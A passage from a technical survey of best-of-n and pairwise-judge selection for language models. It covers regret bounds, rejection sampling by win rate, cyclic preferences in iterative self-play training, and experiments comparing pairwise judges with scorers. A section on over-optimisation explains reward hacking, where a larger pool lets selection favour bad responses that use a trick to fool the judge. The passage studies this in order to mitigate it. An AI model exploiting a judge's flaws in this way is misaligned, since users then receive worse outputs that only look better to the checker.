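Formenti and colleagues compare upper bounds, and a larger bound need not mean a larger error. In this example, though, the typical errors follow the same pattern as the bounds. When all the responses are close in quality, pooling divides the standard error on a pair by √(K/2). For 64 responses with 10 labels per pair, that reduces it from 0.16 to 0.03.

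The gap should be smaller for trained models. A neural network that reads two responses uses the same parameters for every pair and prompt, so training on one pair also affects its predictions for others. Formenti and colleagues present the calculation as a toy example and do not test whether practical preference models lose accuracy by this factor.

A selection rule can also provide the benefit of pooling. The formula for rᵢ ranks responses by their average win rate, so running a round robin and returning the response with the highest average pools the judge's errors in the same way. With either method, pooling helps only if the errors on different pairs are at least partly independent. A knockout gets no such benefit because it acts on each verdict separately.

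The main objection to the argument is that it assumes a scalar truth. Without one, the reward model is *misspecified*, meaning that no choice of rewards gives the right probabilities. In the pool of A, B, C and D, the formula gives rewards of 0.10, 0, 0.11 and −0.21. Under these rewards, A should beat B 60% of the time, but the true rate is 90%. This error of 0.30 remains even with unlimited data, while the error bound for the unrestricted model falls below 0.30 once each pair has 31 labels.

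Which model does better therefore depends on how far preferences are from a scalar rule and on how many labels there are. When labels are few and cycles are rare, pooling data across comparisons probably matters more than representing cycles. Moderate misspecification may also be harmless for best-of-n, which needs only the right winner, not accurate probabilities. Embedding models such as the one Zhang and colleagues propose are a compromise, because they can represent cycles and still pool data.

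### Over-optimisation as the pool grows

Every guarantee above is relative to the judge's own preferences. If those preferences are imperfect, a larger pool is more likely to contain a response that the judge overrates. *Over-optimisation*, or reward hacking, occurs when the judge favours the selected response more and more strongly while its true quality falls.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that with a perfect reward model, picking the highest-scoring response is the best strategy. The paper models what can go wrong by assuming that true reward depends only on certain features of a response. The learned reward also depends on other features, so an unusual response can score highly for reasons unrelated to its quality.

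Huang and colleagues prove how the loss depends on n. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on responses from the reference policy. The *regret* is the difference in true reward between an ideal target policy and best-of-n. A third quantity, the coverage C, measures how rare the target policy's responses are under the reference policy. If the target always gives one response that the reference policy produces one time in 20, then C = 20. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough pool, the regret is at most a constant multiple of

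C · log(1/ε)/n + √(n · ε²)

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response as good as the target's. The second term rises, because selection can multiply a response's probability by up to n. The average squared error can therefore rise from ε² on ordinary responses to as much as nε² on selected ones.

The best pool size balances the two terms. Ignoring logarithms, it is proportional to ε^(−2/3), and the regret at that size is proportional to ε^(2/3). Cutting the reward model's error tenfold makes the best pool about 4.6 times as large and reduces the regret by the same factor. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general, although other methods can make regret fall in proportion to ε. Best-of-n nearly matches those methods if no response is much more likely under the target policy than under the reference policy.

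Their experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, show the same pattern. With a reward model called OASST, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, while the average score of the selected responses kept rising.

The win rate of n/(n + 1) does not reveal this decline, because it is measured with the same imperfect scores. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that this win rate approaches 1 even as the true regret grows in proportion to √n. Similarly, a champion's record in a knockout does not reveal errors that the judge makes consistently.

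The worst cases for scalar best-of-n are also worst cases for a knockout, a sequential pass or a round robin, because a scalar reward model can act as the pairwise judge and each method then returns the response with the highest score. The upper bound on error also carries over. If a judge's estimate of a response's average win rate has a mean squared error of ε² under the reference policy, its mean squared error on selected responses is at most nε², whatever the selection rule.

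Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are bad but use a trick that makes the judge prefer them to all others. The pool contains at least one such response 8% of the time when n = 8, 47% when n = 64 and 92% when n = 256. When it does, and the judge is deterministic, every procedure that returns the Condorcet winner or the highest score selects one of these bad responses.

Comparison can help if a flawed response misleads the judge only when the judge reads it alone. Suppose one response in five is correct, and the judge recognises the flaw whenever it sees a correct response alongside. A larger pool is then more likely to contain a correct response, which eliminates the flawed one if they meet. If correct responses beat all the others, even a knockout always returns a correct one if the pool contains one. This advantage comes from the judge seeing both responses together, so a tournament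 run on scores that a model gave separately would not provide it.

Noise can also limit the damage from a response that the judge overrates. If that response has a 70% chance of winning each match, it wins a 64-response knockout 12% of the time. But an excellent response with the same chance per match is no more likely to win the knockout, so noise reduces both the risk and the benefit of selection.

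Pairwise preference models have errors that a search can find. Formenti and colleagues trained five of them on separate sets of prompts and used another language model's verdicts as the correct answers. The average of the five was wrong on 24% of new comparisons, but on 41% of the tenth where they disagreed most. The search used two language models trained to generate pairs of responses in a contest over this disagreement. It raised the share of pairs with both high disagreement and a wrong verdict from 4.4% to 9.6%, although the overall share of wrong verdicts fell from 34% to 19%.

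One remedy for over-optimisation is to limit how strongly selection can favour a response, however many samples the system draws. Huang and colleagues do this with *inference-time pessimism*, which raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold. A separate setting controls how strict this limit is. For any fixed setting, the method's guarantee does not get worse as the number of samples grows, and with the right setting it reaches the best possible rate.

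The best remedy depends on how developers measure success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures regret in win rates instead of rewards. By that standard, ordinary best-of-n is optimal if n is chosen well, while Huang and colleagues' method can be suboptimal. Best-of-n can still lead to reward hacking when n is too large, so the paper proposes a version with a second parameter, M. This version behaves much like ordinary best-of-n until n reaches about M, and drawing more samples beyond that does not reduce its performance.

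Huang and colleagues' method needs a score for every response on a common scale, which a knockout does not produce. A system with only a pairwise judge could score each response by its average win rate against a fixed sample of opponents, though this takes more judge calls. It could also keep the pool small, which limits over-optimisation under any selection rule.

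## Rejection sampling without a scalar score

Best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring response, even if its lead is tiny or its score is wrong. Rejection sampling, in the strict statistical sense, accepts each response with a probability that rises with its score. A single setting controls how strongly the score affects that probability. But the procedure needs a score for each response, which a pairwise judge doesn't provide.

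### Accepting responses at random

The aim is to sample from a version of the reference policy in which high-scoring responses are more common:

π_β(y) = π(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all policies, this one has the highest average reward after subtracting β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Computing Z would mean scoring every possible response, but rejection sampling does not need it:

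1. Draw a response y from the reference policy.
2. Accept it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest score any response can get.
3. Otherwise, discard it and draw again.

Liu and colleagues brought this procedure to language models in their 2023 paper on statistical rejection sampling. Suppose the reference policy produces three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 0, 1 and 2.

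| Setting | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β very large | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1 |
| β = 5 | 43% | 31% | 26% | 1.3 |
| β = 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 2.6 |
| β = 0.5 | 4% | 16% | 80% | 4.0 |
| β close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| Best-of-4 | 6% | 35% | 59% | 4 |

With a large β, rejection sampling accepts almost every response and so reproduces the reference policy, while with β close to 0 it accepts only the top response. Best-of-4 matches none of the other rows because it uses only the order of the scores. If the top score were 100 instead of 2, best-of-4 would give the same result, but rejection sampling with β = 1 would accept almost nothing except the top response.

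In practice, r_max is unknown, so Liu and colleagues draw 64 responses and use the highest score among those not yet accepted. The best response in the sample is then accepted with probability exp(0) = 1, and as β approaches 0, the procedure becomes best-of-n. They recommend a small β only for an accurate reward model. Of the four values they tried (0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5), 0.5 gave the highest win rate according to their own judge.

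The accepted responses serve as training data. A model trained on pairs made from 8 accepted responses beat the reference summaries 71.9% of the time, with another language model as the judge. A model trained on the matches of a full knockout among all 64 responses beat them 71.1% of the time. The difference is small, but accepting at random did at least as well with far fewer training pairs.

*Ada-RS* (2026) uses random acceptance to train models to reason at length only when it helps. It has two versions, both of which need numerical rewards. One accepts pairs of responses according to their difference in reward, and the other accepts single responses according to their reward relative to the rest of the group.

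### No size and no minimum standard

A verdict that A is better than B does not show by how much. A probability that A is better is more informative, but no scores can reproduce the cycle in the earlier pool of A, B, C and D, so the acceptance formula, which needs scores, cannot be used there.

A pairwise judge also provides no threshold for rejecting every response. A tournament returns a winner even if the whole pool is bad. If 1% of the reference policy's responses are acceptable, a pool of 64 contains no acceptable response 53% of the time, and even a perfect judge then picks a bad one.

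Scores learned from comparisons also don't provide a minimum standard. Only the differences between them matter, so a score of zero has no special meaning. The standard has to come from some other kind of data.

### Letting people reject both responses

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, collect that data by giving labellers an outside option, which is to reject every response they see. Their reward model fixes the score of this option at zero, so the probability that a labeller chooses response i is

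exp(R(yᵢ)) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(R(yⱼ)))

When two responses score 1 and −1, labellers choose the first 67% of the time, the second 9%, and neither 24%. Adding a constant to both scores would change how often labellers reject both, so the data determine the zero point. A score above zero means labellers would usually accept the response rather than reject it.

A threshold of zero becomes less reliable as the number of samples grows, because the highest score is increasingly likely to be an overestimate. Suppose that 95% of responses to a hard prompt score below zero. The best of 32 then scores below zero only 19% of the time. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold with the number of samples, so that the best of 32 falls below it as often as a single response falls below zero. In this example, 99.84% of individual responses would have to score below the new threshold.

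In a test of the method, a small language model had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier with added noise replaced human labellers. The system drew 16 responses and returned the best one if it scored above 0.599. Otherwise, it drew 16 more and required a score above 0.748.

| | Best-of-32, threshold 0 | Two rounds of 16, raised thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses accepted | 210 | 63 |
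| Good responses accepted | 1,539 | 1,053 |
| Good responses refused | 74 | 548 |
| Bad responses refused | 177 | 336 |

The method accepted 70% fewer bad responses, but the share of good ones it accepted fell from 95.4% to 65.7%. Of its 884 refusals, 62% were of acceptable responses. This is reasonable if refused questions go to a person, but a problem if the user gets nothing. The outcomes in the results table add up to 2,000, although the text reports 1,000 test prompts. Because the experiment used simulated labels and a single narrow task, it shows that the trade-off exists but not how large it would be elsewhere.

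The model scores each response separately, so using it reintroduces a scalar score. A system with only a pairwise judge could compare its champion with a reference response that just meets the standard, and refuse to answer if the champion loses. This takes only one more comparison, but the system needs a reference response for every prompt. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, the champion might lose to the reference response even though another response in the pool would have beaten it.

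### Acceptance by win rate

A pairwise judge can supply a number for rejection sampling if every candidate faces the same opponents. Let s(y) be the probability that y beats a random response from the reference policy, counting a tie as half a win. The procedure is:

1. Draw m responses from the reference policy to serve as opponents.
2. Draw a candidate y and estimate s(y) by comparing it with each opponent.
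3. Accept y with probability exp((s(y) − 1)/β). Otherwise, draw a new candidate.

This procedure is an original derivation from published parts, not an established method with experiments behind it. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, give the objective behind it, which is a policy's win rate against the reference policy minus β times the KL divergence between them. A policy's win rate is the average of s(y) over its responses, so s(y) plays the part of the reward, and the best policy is

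π(y) · exp(s(y)/β) / Z

Strict rejection sampling draws from exactly this distribution. The closest precedent for the score is the one Liu and colleagues derive from comparisons with a single baseline response. Their score is a log-odds, which has no upper limit, so r_max has to be estimated from the sample. Because a win rate cannot exceed 1, r_max can be set to 1 before any sampling.

Comparing each of n candidates with m opponents takes n · m judge calls, or twice as many if the judge compares each pair in both orders. For a fixed m, the number of calls grows in proportion to n, while a round robin grows with n². With 64 candidates and 8 opponents, this method takes 512 comparisons instead of the 2,016 in a round robin.

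Suppose the reference policy produces A, B, C and D equally often. Their win rates are then 0.60, 0.50, 0.61 and 0.29, and the accepted responses have these shares:

| β | A | B | C | D | Average candidates per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 25% | 28% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 22% | 35% | 10% | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 14% | 45% | 2% | 86 |

The cycle among A, B and C causes no difficulty here, because each response still has a definite win rate. But strong selection takes many comparisons. With 25 opponents per candidate, 86 candidates require 2,150. Most of these are needed because the bound is 1, far above any response's win rate in this example. Using the true maximum of 0.6125 instead would reduce the average from 86 candidates to 1.8 without changing the shares. However, the true maximum is unknown in practice, and an estimate that is too low would make the sampler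 accept the best responses less often than the formula requires.

The average number of candidates is at most exp(1/(2β)), because the reference policy's own responses have an average win rate of exactly one half against that policy. This limit is 7.4 for β = 0.25 and 148 for β = 0.1.

Errors in the win rates also matter more when β is small. With 25 opponents and one judge call per opponent, an estimate near one half has a standard error of 0.10. At β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the acceptance probability by a factor of 2.7.

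Win rates against the reference policy also do not provide a minimum standard. They average one half however bad that policy is, so a low acceptance rate is not evidence of a bad pool. However, Zhang and colleagues describe a more general objective in which the opponent can be any fixed policy, not just the reference policy. If all the opponents were acceptable responses to the same prompt and every candidate in the pool usually lost to them, that would be a reason to return none of the candidates.

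### Training repeatedly on the winners

So far, the reference policy has stayed fixed, but developers often fine-tune the model on the responses they keep. Lambert calls this one of the most widely used methods in preference training. Developers can then draw new responses from the fine-tuned model and repeat the process.

With a scalar score, each round of best-of-n moves the model further toward high-scoring responses. If each new model exactly reproduces the previous model's best-of-n output, T rounds are equivalent to one round with a pool of nᵀ responses, so four rounds of best-of-8 are equivalent to best-of-4,096. Yang and colleagues prove that repeated best-of-n converges, and they also cover versions that mix the reference policy back in each round. Their proof assumes that every preference comes from a scalar reward, so it does not apply to cyclic preferences.

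Suppose instead that A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and that the model produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their win rates against the model are

- A: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5
- B: 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375
- C: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625

C gains most because it beats A, the most common response. As C becomes common, B gains because it beats C, and then A gains because it beats B. The table shows what happens when each round accepts responses by win rate with β = 0.25 and the new model reproduces the accepted responses exactly.

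| Round | A | B | C | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | A |
| 1 | 47% | 14% | 39% | A |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 65% | C |
| 3 | 7% | 20% | 73% | C |
| 4 | 2% | 55% | 43% | B |
| 5 | 2% | 88% | 10% | B |
| 6 | 7% | 92% | 2% | B |
| 7 | 33% | 66% | <1% | B |
| 8 | 78% | 21% | <1% | A |

After eight rounds, A is the most common response again, but the shares are further from equal than at the start. Because the three exponents s(y)/β always have the same sum, the product of the three shares never rises. That product is largest when the shares are equal, and in the table it falls from 0.031 to about 0.0001, so the swings grow.

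The effect does not depend on the acceptance formula either. Training on the winner of a single comparison between two samples multiplies each response's share by twice its win rate. C's share then rises from 0.25 to 0.31 in the first round, and the shares circle as before.

Stronger selection makes the jumps sharper. If each round keeps only the response that does best against the current model, the model produces only C, then only B, then only A, in an endless cycle. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that if such a sequence settles, it has reached an equilibrium, but also shows that it need not settle. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) reports the same oscillation in Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ.

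A developer would therefore release a model that mostly produces C if training stops after round 3, or mostly produces B if it stops after round 6. In both cases, the model's win rate against the previous one would make it look like an improvement.

### Updates that aim at a maximal lottery

A different goal, from game theory, is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is a maximal lottery over everything the model can produce, known in training research as a Nash equilibrium. In the example, it picks A, B and C with probability one third each.

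Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), a training method from 2024, tries to reach this policy by having the current model compete with itself. A closely related method from Umer and colleagues samples several responses per prompt, averages each response's preference score against the others, and trains the model so that the change in each response's log-probability follows that average. This is the same kind of step as acceptance by win rate, but it changes the probabilities directly instead of discarding responses.

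SPPO's guarantee does not rule out the circling, because it applies to the average of the policies from all rounds. In the table above, the average over rounds 0 to 8 is 28% A, 44% B and 29% C, which is much closer to one third each than the final policy is. The average converges if the step size suits the number of rounds, but Munos and colleagues note that the individual policies may keep oscillating around the equilibrium. Using the average policy requires storing every model from training and picking one at random for each answer, which is impractical for large models.

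A guarantee for the *last iterate*, meaning the final policy, avoids this problem. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods by how many rounds each needs to bring a policy's gap below δ. The gap is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half, so a gap of 0.1 means no response beats the policy more than 55% of the time.

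| Method | Rounds grow roughly as | Guarantee applies to |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1/δ² | Average policy |
| ONPO | 1/δ | Average policy |
| MPO | 1/δ² | Final policy |
| EGPO | 1/δ | Final policy |
| OMWU | log(1/δ) | Final policy |

Optimistic multiplicative weights update (OMWU) first takes a trial step using the previous win rates. It then measures win rates against the resulting policy and uses them for the real step, which damps the oscillation. The theorem by Chen, Zhou and colleagues assumes that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. The three-way cycle meets this condition, but the pool of A, B, C and D does not, because its only maximal lottery gives D zero probability. An older theorem covers games with a single equilibrium, but its bound on the number of rounds can be exponentially larger.

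Most methods with a guarantee for the final policy add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Munos and colleagues take this approach with Nash-MD. Each round starts from a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, and raises the probability of responses that often beat the mixture:

new policy(y) ∝ mixture(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ mixture))

This has the same form as acceptance by win rate, with β = 1/η and both candidates and opponents drawn from the mixture. The KL divergence between the penalised equilibrium and the policy after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, it takes about 8,000 rounds to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1, so the theorem is more useful for showing that the circling stops than for deciding how long to train.

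The penalised equilibrium also differs from the maximal lottery. In the three-way cycle, with τ = 0.25 and a reference policy that gives A 50%, B 25% and C 25%, the equilibrium gives A 40%, B 24% and C 36%. A smaller penalty brings these shares closer to one third but weakens the guarantee.

Munos and colleagues tried several mixtures on a summarisation task, with a large language model as the judge. One model was trained against a mixture that gave the reference policy a weight of 0.125. It beat a model trained by pure self-play in 59% of comparisons and a model trained only against the reference policy in 84%. The researchers did not tune each method separately, so the comparison is only rough.

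The convergence rates above are all given in rounds, not judge calls, and assume that the win rates are known. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that this leaves out a central difficulty, because a system can learn the win rates only through costly comparisons that it must choose itself.

Representing cycles does not guarantee a better model either. Umer and colleagues trained SPPO and its relative with both a Bradley-Terry reward model and a model that can represent cycles, at two sizes each. In all four cases, the latter led to a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 but also to longer responses. The length-corrected win rate was lower in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points.

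For best-of-n on a single prompt, a system can compute the maximal lottery's probabilities exactly, without training, by having the judge compare every pair in the pool and then solving a standard linear program.

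## Experiments that compare pairwise selection with scoring

A controlled experiment should change only whether the judge compares pairs of responses or scores each one. Both methods should choose from the same pool, and both judges should have the same base model and training data. Either both judges or neither should reason in writing before answering. Most published experiments change several of these at once.

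The token budget is the hardest part to match. Suppose a pool has 16 responses of 1,000 tokens each, and the judge writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per call. Scoring every response once takes 48,000 tokens. A tournament with 48 comparisons takes 192,000, because it needs three times as many calls and the judge reads two responses in each. With 192,000 tokens, a scorer could rate every response four times and average the ratings, which would break many ties and reduce random errors.

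### Judges that reason against scorers that do not

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to mathematics problems in pairs. It checks both solutions in writing, then labels each one correct or incorrect. The labels drive an unusual knockout:

1. Group the solutions by their final answer.
2. Pair each solution with one from a different group. Any solution without an opponent stays in the pool.
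3. If the judge labels only one of the two correct, that one advances. If it labels both correct, one advances at random. If it labels both incorrect, drop both.
4. Repeat until one solution is left or all the remaining solutions have the same answer.

A match can eliminate both solutions, and solutions with the same answer are never compared, so the bracket often needs fewer than n − 1 comparisons. The published pseudocode doesn't handle the case where the judge rejects both of the last two solutions.

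The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over pools of 16, 32 and 64 solutions from three language models. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems up to high-school competition level, and Olympiad Bench is harder. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution, while a process reward model scores each step and averages the results.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|
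| Preference model that reads pairs, no reasoning | 62.4 | 27.8 |
| Best outcome reward model | 66.1 | 30.0 |
| Best process reward model | 66.3 | 28.1 |
| Majority voting | 69.4 | 32.8 |
| PairJudge RM with knockout | 73.0 | 33.9 |

This lead cannot be attributed to comparison alone, because PairJudge RM, unlike the reward models, also reasons in text. The only other model that reads two solutions at once does not reason in text either, and it came last on MATH-500. PairJudge RM's training data, 432,000 judgments written by Gemini 1.5 Flash, also differed in kind from the scorers'.

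The grouping step gives the knockout a further advantage because it uses some of the same information as majority voting. Suppose 48 of 64 solutions give one answer and 16 give another. The first round has only 16 matches, so 32 solutions with the common answer advance without a match. Even if the judge picked every winner at random, the common answer would lose only about once in 50,000 tournaments, compared with 25% of the time in an ordinary knockout. The scorers did not use this information, so majority voting is the more informative baseline. PairJudge RM beats majority voting by 3.6 percentage points on MATH-500 and by 1.1 on Olympiad Bench, where majority voting did better in two of the nine combinations of model and pool size.

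*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports a much larger gap, with similar confounds. Its judges reason at length about two responses and must pick one. They are trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one. The experiment ran a knockout tournament among 32 responses to each question and compared the winner with the response picked by Skywork-Reward, a scalar reward model.

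| Selector | MMLU-Pro | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 27B parameters | 67.0 | 56.3 | 44.0 |
| Pairwise judge, 7B | 69.1 | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| Pairwise judge, 32B | 81.3 | 89.8 | 61.1 |
| Pairwise judge, 32B, five calls per match | 83.0 | 91.8 | 64.3 |

The smaller judge's lead is 25.7 points in mathematics but only 2.1 on MMLU-Pro. A judge that reasons can solve a mathematics problem itself, which would help it whether it read one solution or two. The scalar baseline is also weak on these tasks. In a separate test on pairs from the same benchmark, a 27B Skywork scorer chose the correct response 48.6% of the time, no better than chance.

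The same paper also measures how much reasoning helps a judge that compares pairs. Its *DirectJudge* models have the same base models and training data as the reasoning judges but answer without reasoning first. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a test made of response pairs, reasoning raised accuracy from 79.5% to 90.0% for the 7B judge and from 90.9% to 98.3% for the 32B judge. Skywork-Reward, which scores one response at a time without generating text, reached 98.1%. The paper does not include a reasoning scorer trained on the same data, so its results cannot isolate the effect of comparing pairs.

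The gap is smaller against a stronger baseline. With eight solutions to each MATH problem, a 7B process reward model selected a correct one 87.8% of the time and the 7B pairwise judge 88.7%. The 88.7% corresponds to the version with eight calls per match, or 56 per problem. With one call per match, the judge reached 88.2%, below the 88.5% of a 72B process reward model.

### The same model in both roles

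Liu and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They trained a new version of the pairwise judge and a critic that reasons about one solution at a time, using the same compute budget, problems and solutions for both. On solutions from another model, the pairwise judge's labels were right 70.4% of the time on MATH-500, and the critic's were right 67.7% of the time. On Olympiad Bench, the figures were 64.2% and 56.9%. The two solutions in every test pair had different answers, so a judge that read both could use the fact that at most one was right.

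The better labels made little difference to selection. With 64 solutions per problem, the pairwise knockout solved 79.2% of MATH-500. A majority vote among the solutions the critic accepted solved 78.6%, which is three fewer problems. Choosing the solution the critic rated most likely to be correct solved 76.4%, and this method was less accurate with 64 solutions than with 32. The critic's probabilities were erratic, and it gave two nearly identical correct solutions 0.0006 and 0.9999.

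Singh and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. One model writes the solutions and then judges them, on a scale from 1 to 10 in both conditions. To score, it rates each solution alone, and the highest rating wins. To compare, it rates two solutions side by side. The comparisons follow a variant of a Swiss tournament:

1. Pair the solutions at random, then continue until each has met at least two opponents, choosing opponents with similar results so far.
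2. Sort the solutions by their current results and compare close neighbours, up to eight places apart, until the budget runs out.
3. Return the solution with the highest weighted win rate.

The weight of a comparison is the difference between the two ratings divided by 9, with a minimum of 0.1. Narrow results, which are more likely to be noise, therefore get little weight. If a solution wins one comparison 9 to 2 and loses another 6 to 7, the weights are 7/9 and 1/9, so its win rate is 0.875 instead of the unweighted 0.5.

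The table shows how much pairwise comparison gained over scoring when both chose from the same pool of solutions. CodeContests and LiveCodeBench are sets of programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite consists of 300 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects. Each pool had 16 solutions, except in SWE-bench Lite, where each had 8. The last column gives each gain as a number of problems.

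| Problem set | Model | Gain in percentage points | Extra problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | GPT-OSS-20B | 7.3 | 12 of 165 |
| CodeContests | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 | 11 of 165 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | GPT-OSS-20B | 8.6 | 24 of 279 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4.3 | 12 of 279 |
| HMMT | GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0 | 3 of 30 |
| HMMT | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.7 | 2 of 30 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0 | 15 of 300 |

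The HMMT gains are too small to mean much alone, but they all have the same sign. On SWE-bench Lite, comparison solved 33.3% of the issues and scoring solved 28.3%. Chance alone could plausibly produce this gap if the two methods had different outcomes on more than about 58 of the 300 issues.

The main confound is the number of ratings. At the largest budget, 48 comparisons among 16 solutions, each solution gets six ratings on average, while the scoring baseline uses one. Part of the gain could therefore come from averaging.

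Ties further weaken the scoring baseline. On one programming problem, the model gave 12 of the 16 solutions a score of 10/10 and selected one that was too slow. The published rankings for SWE-bench Lite suggest that scoring often tied there too, and that the system then took the first patch on the list. In three of the five examples, scoring selected the first patch. Taking the first patch in a tie would explain why scoring solved only six more issues than no selection. Rating each patch several times or using a finer scale would have made the baseline stronger.

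Singh and colleagues also matched the total number of model calls. Of 64 calls, the scoring method uses 32 to write solutions and 32 to rate each one once, while the pairwise method uses 16 to write solutions and 48 to compare them. Averaged over the programming sets, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached about 33% with scoring and 45% with comparison. The larger pool should have favoured scoring, since it was more likely to contain a correct solution, so this result is stronger evidence for pairwise comparison than the results with equal pools.

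Two methods that make the same number of calls can still use different numbers of tokens. With the sizes assumed at the start of this section, judging takes 192,000 tokens for the pairwise method and 96,000 for scoring, but the pairwise method generates 16 fewer solutions. It therefore uses fewer tokens overall if each solution takes more than 6,000 tokens to produce, including the model's reasoning.

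In another experiment, the system repeatedly merged 16 solutions to AIME problems into new ones. Keeping the best eight by pairwise comparison every two rounds brought accuracy to 93.3% sooner than merging without a filter, but choosing the eight by score was slower than not filtering.

A training experiment by Singh and colleagues is harder to interpret. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write solutions and compare them, and another to write solutions and score them. With 16 solutions, the comparing model led by 6.5 to 7.3 points on three programming sets. But it had also become better at writing solutions, by about 6 points on CodeContests, where its total lead was 7.3. Most of that lead may have come from having better solutions to choose from.

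### Tests on single pairs

Experiments on pairs are cheaper and easier to control. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models judge 1,000 pairs of research proposals in which one proposal is a tampered copy of the other. For scoring, each model rates every proposal three times from 0 to 100, and equal averages count as half right. Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when scoring than when comparing. The best scorer, Claude Opus 5, reached 68.8%. The gap doesn't come from relying on a single rating or from counting ties as wrong, since the experiment did neither. However, tampered copies suit comparison unusually well because the judge can look for the one difference, while two independent samples from a language model usually differ throughout.

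How an experiment counts ties can change its result considerably. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) gave one judge 500 pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect. When judging programs separately, it accepted 96.4% of the correct ones and rejected 62.2% of the incorrect ones. It got both verdicts right in 59.2% of pairs, but chose the correct program in 86.2% when comparing the two directly. These figures imply that its separate verdicts tied in 40.2% of pairs, with both programs accepted in 37.2% and both rejected in 3.0%. Breaking these ties at random would pick the correct program half the time, so selection by separate verdicts would be right in 79.3% of pairs. The advantage of comparison is therefore 27 points if ties count as errors and about 7 points if they are broken at random.

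A judge's accuracy on pairs also does not carry over directly to a larger pool. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), judges scored the work of research agents, and their accuracy fell when they had to find the one verified result among four to seven flawed alternatives instead of a single flawed one. Some decline is unavoidable. For example, a judge that is right on 80% of pairs, with independent errors, prefers the best of six responses to all five others only 33% of the time.

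### What extra comparisons buy

If pairwise comparison is worth the compute, a schedule with few comparisons should keep most of the benefit. *Reward Reasoning Model* tested this with eight solutions per MATH problem, using either a knockout tournament or a round robin with results converted to Elo ratings. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Schedule | Judge calls | 7B judge | 32B judge |
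|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | 7 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| Round robin | 28 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
| Knockout, eight calls per match | 56 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| Round robin, eight calls per match | 224 | 88.8 | 90.5 |

Increasing the number of calls from 7 to 224 adds about half a point. The pool leaves little room for improvement, because even a perfect selector would reach only 91.7%. The difference was larger in the chess experiment by Guan and Du, where the round robin avoided more than half of the knockout's selection failures.

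The choice of pairs also matters when the budget is fixed. On the 131 problems of LiveCodeBench v6, Singh and colleagues reached 76.3% with their schedule and 72.5% with 48 random pairings, a difference of five problems.

A system can also use extra compute to sample a larger pool. *OpenDeepThink* collected all 780 comparisons among 40 solutions per problem and simulated different ways to divide a budget between writing solutions and comparing them. The best pool size grew roughly as the budget to the power 0.6. With ten times the budget, the best pool would be about four times as large, with about 2.5 times as many comparisons per solution. *BOSS* (2026) uses a single token budget for both writing and comparing. It compares only one representative of each common final answer, and returns the most common answer if no tokens remain for comparisons.

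### When scoring does as well or better

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten judges on eight datasets in mathematics, programming and instruction following. Each pool had ten responses. One was the model's *greedy* response, produced by always taking the most likely next token, and the other nine were random samples. They measured the value of a selector as

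h = (accuracy of the selected response − accuracy of the greedy response) / (accuracy of a perfect selector − accuracy of the greedy response)

A selector with h = 0 is no better than returning the greedy response. Some judges could both compare and rate, so part of the experiment compares the two methods on the same model. A round robin of 45 pairs did better than ratings from 1 to 5 on seven of the eight datasets. On the eighth, both were worse than the greedy response. The ratings were too lenient, and some judges gave all ten responses the same high rating.

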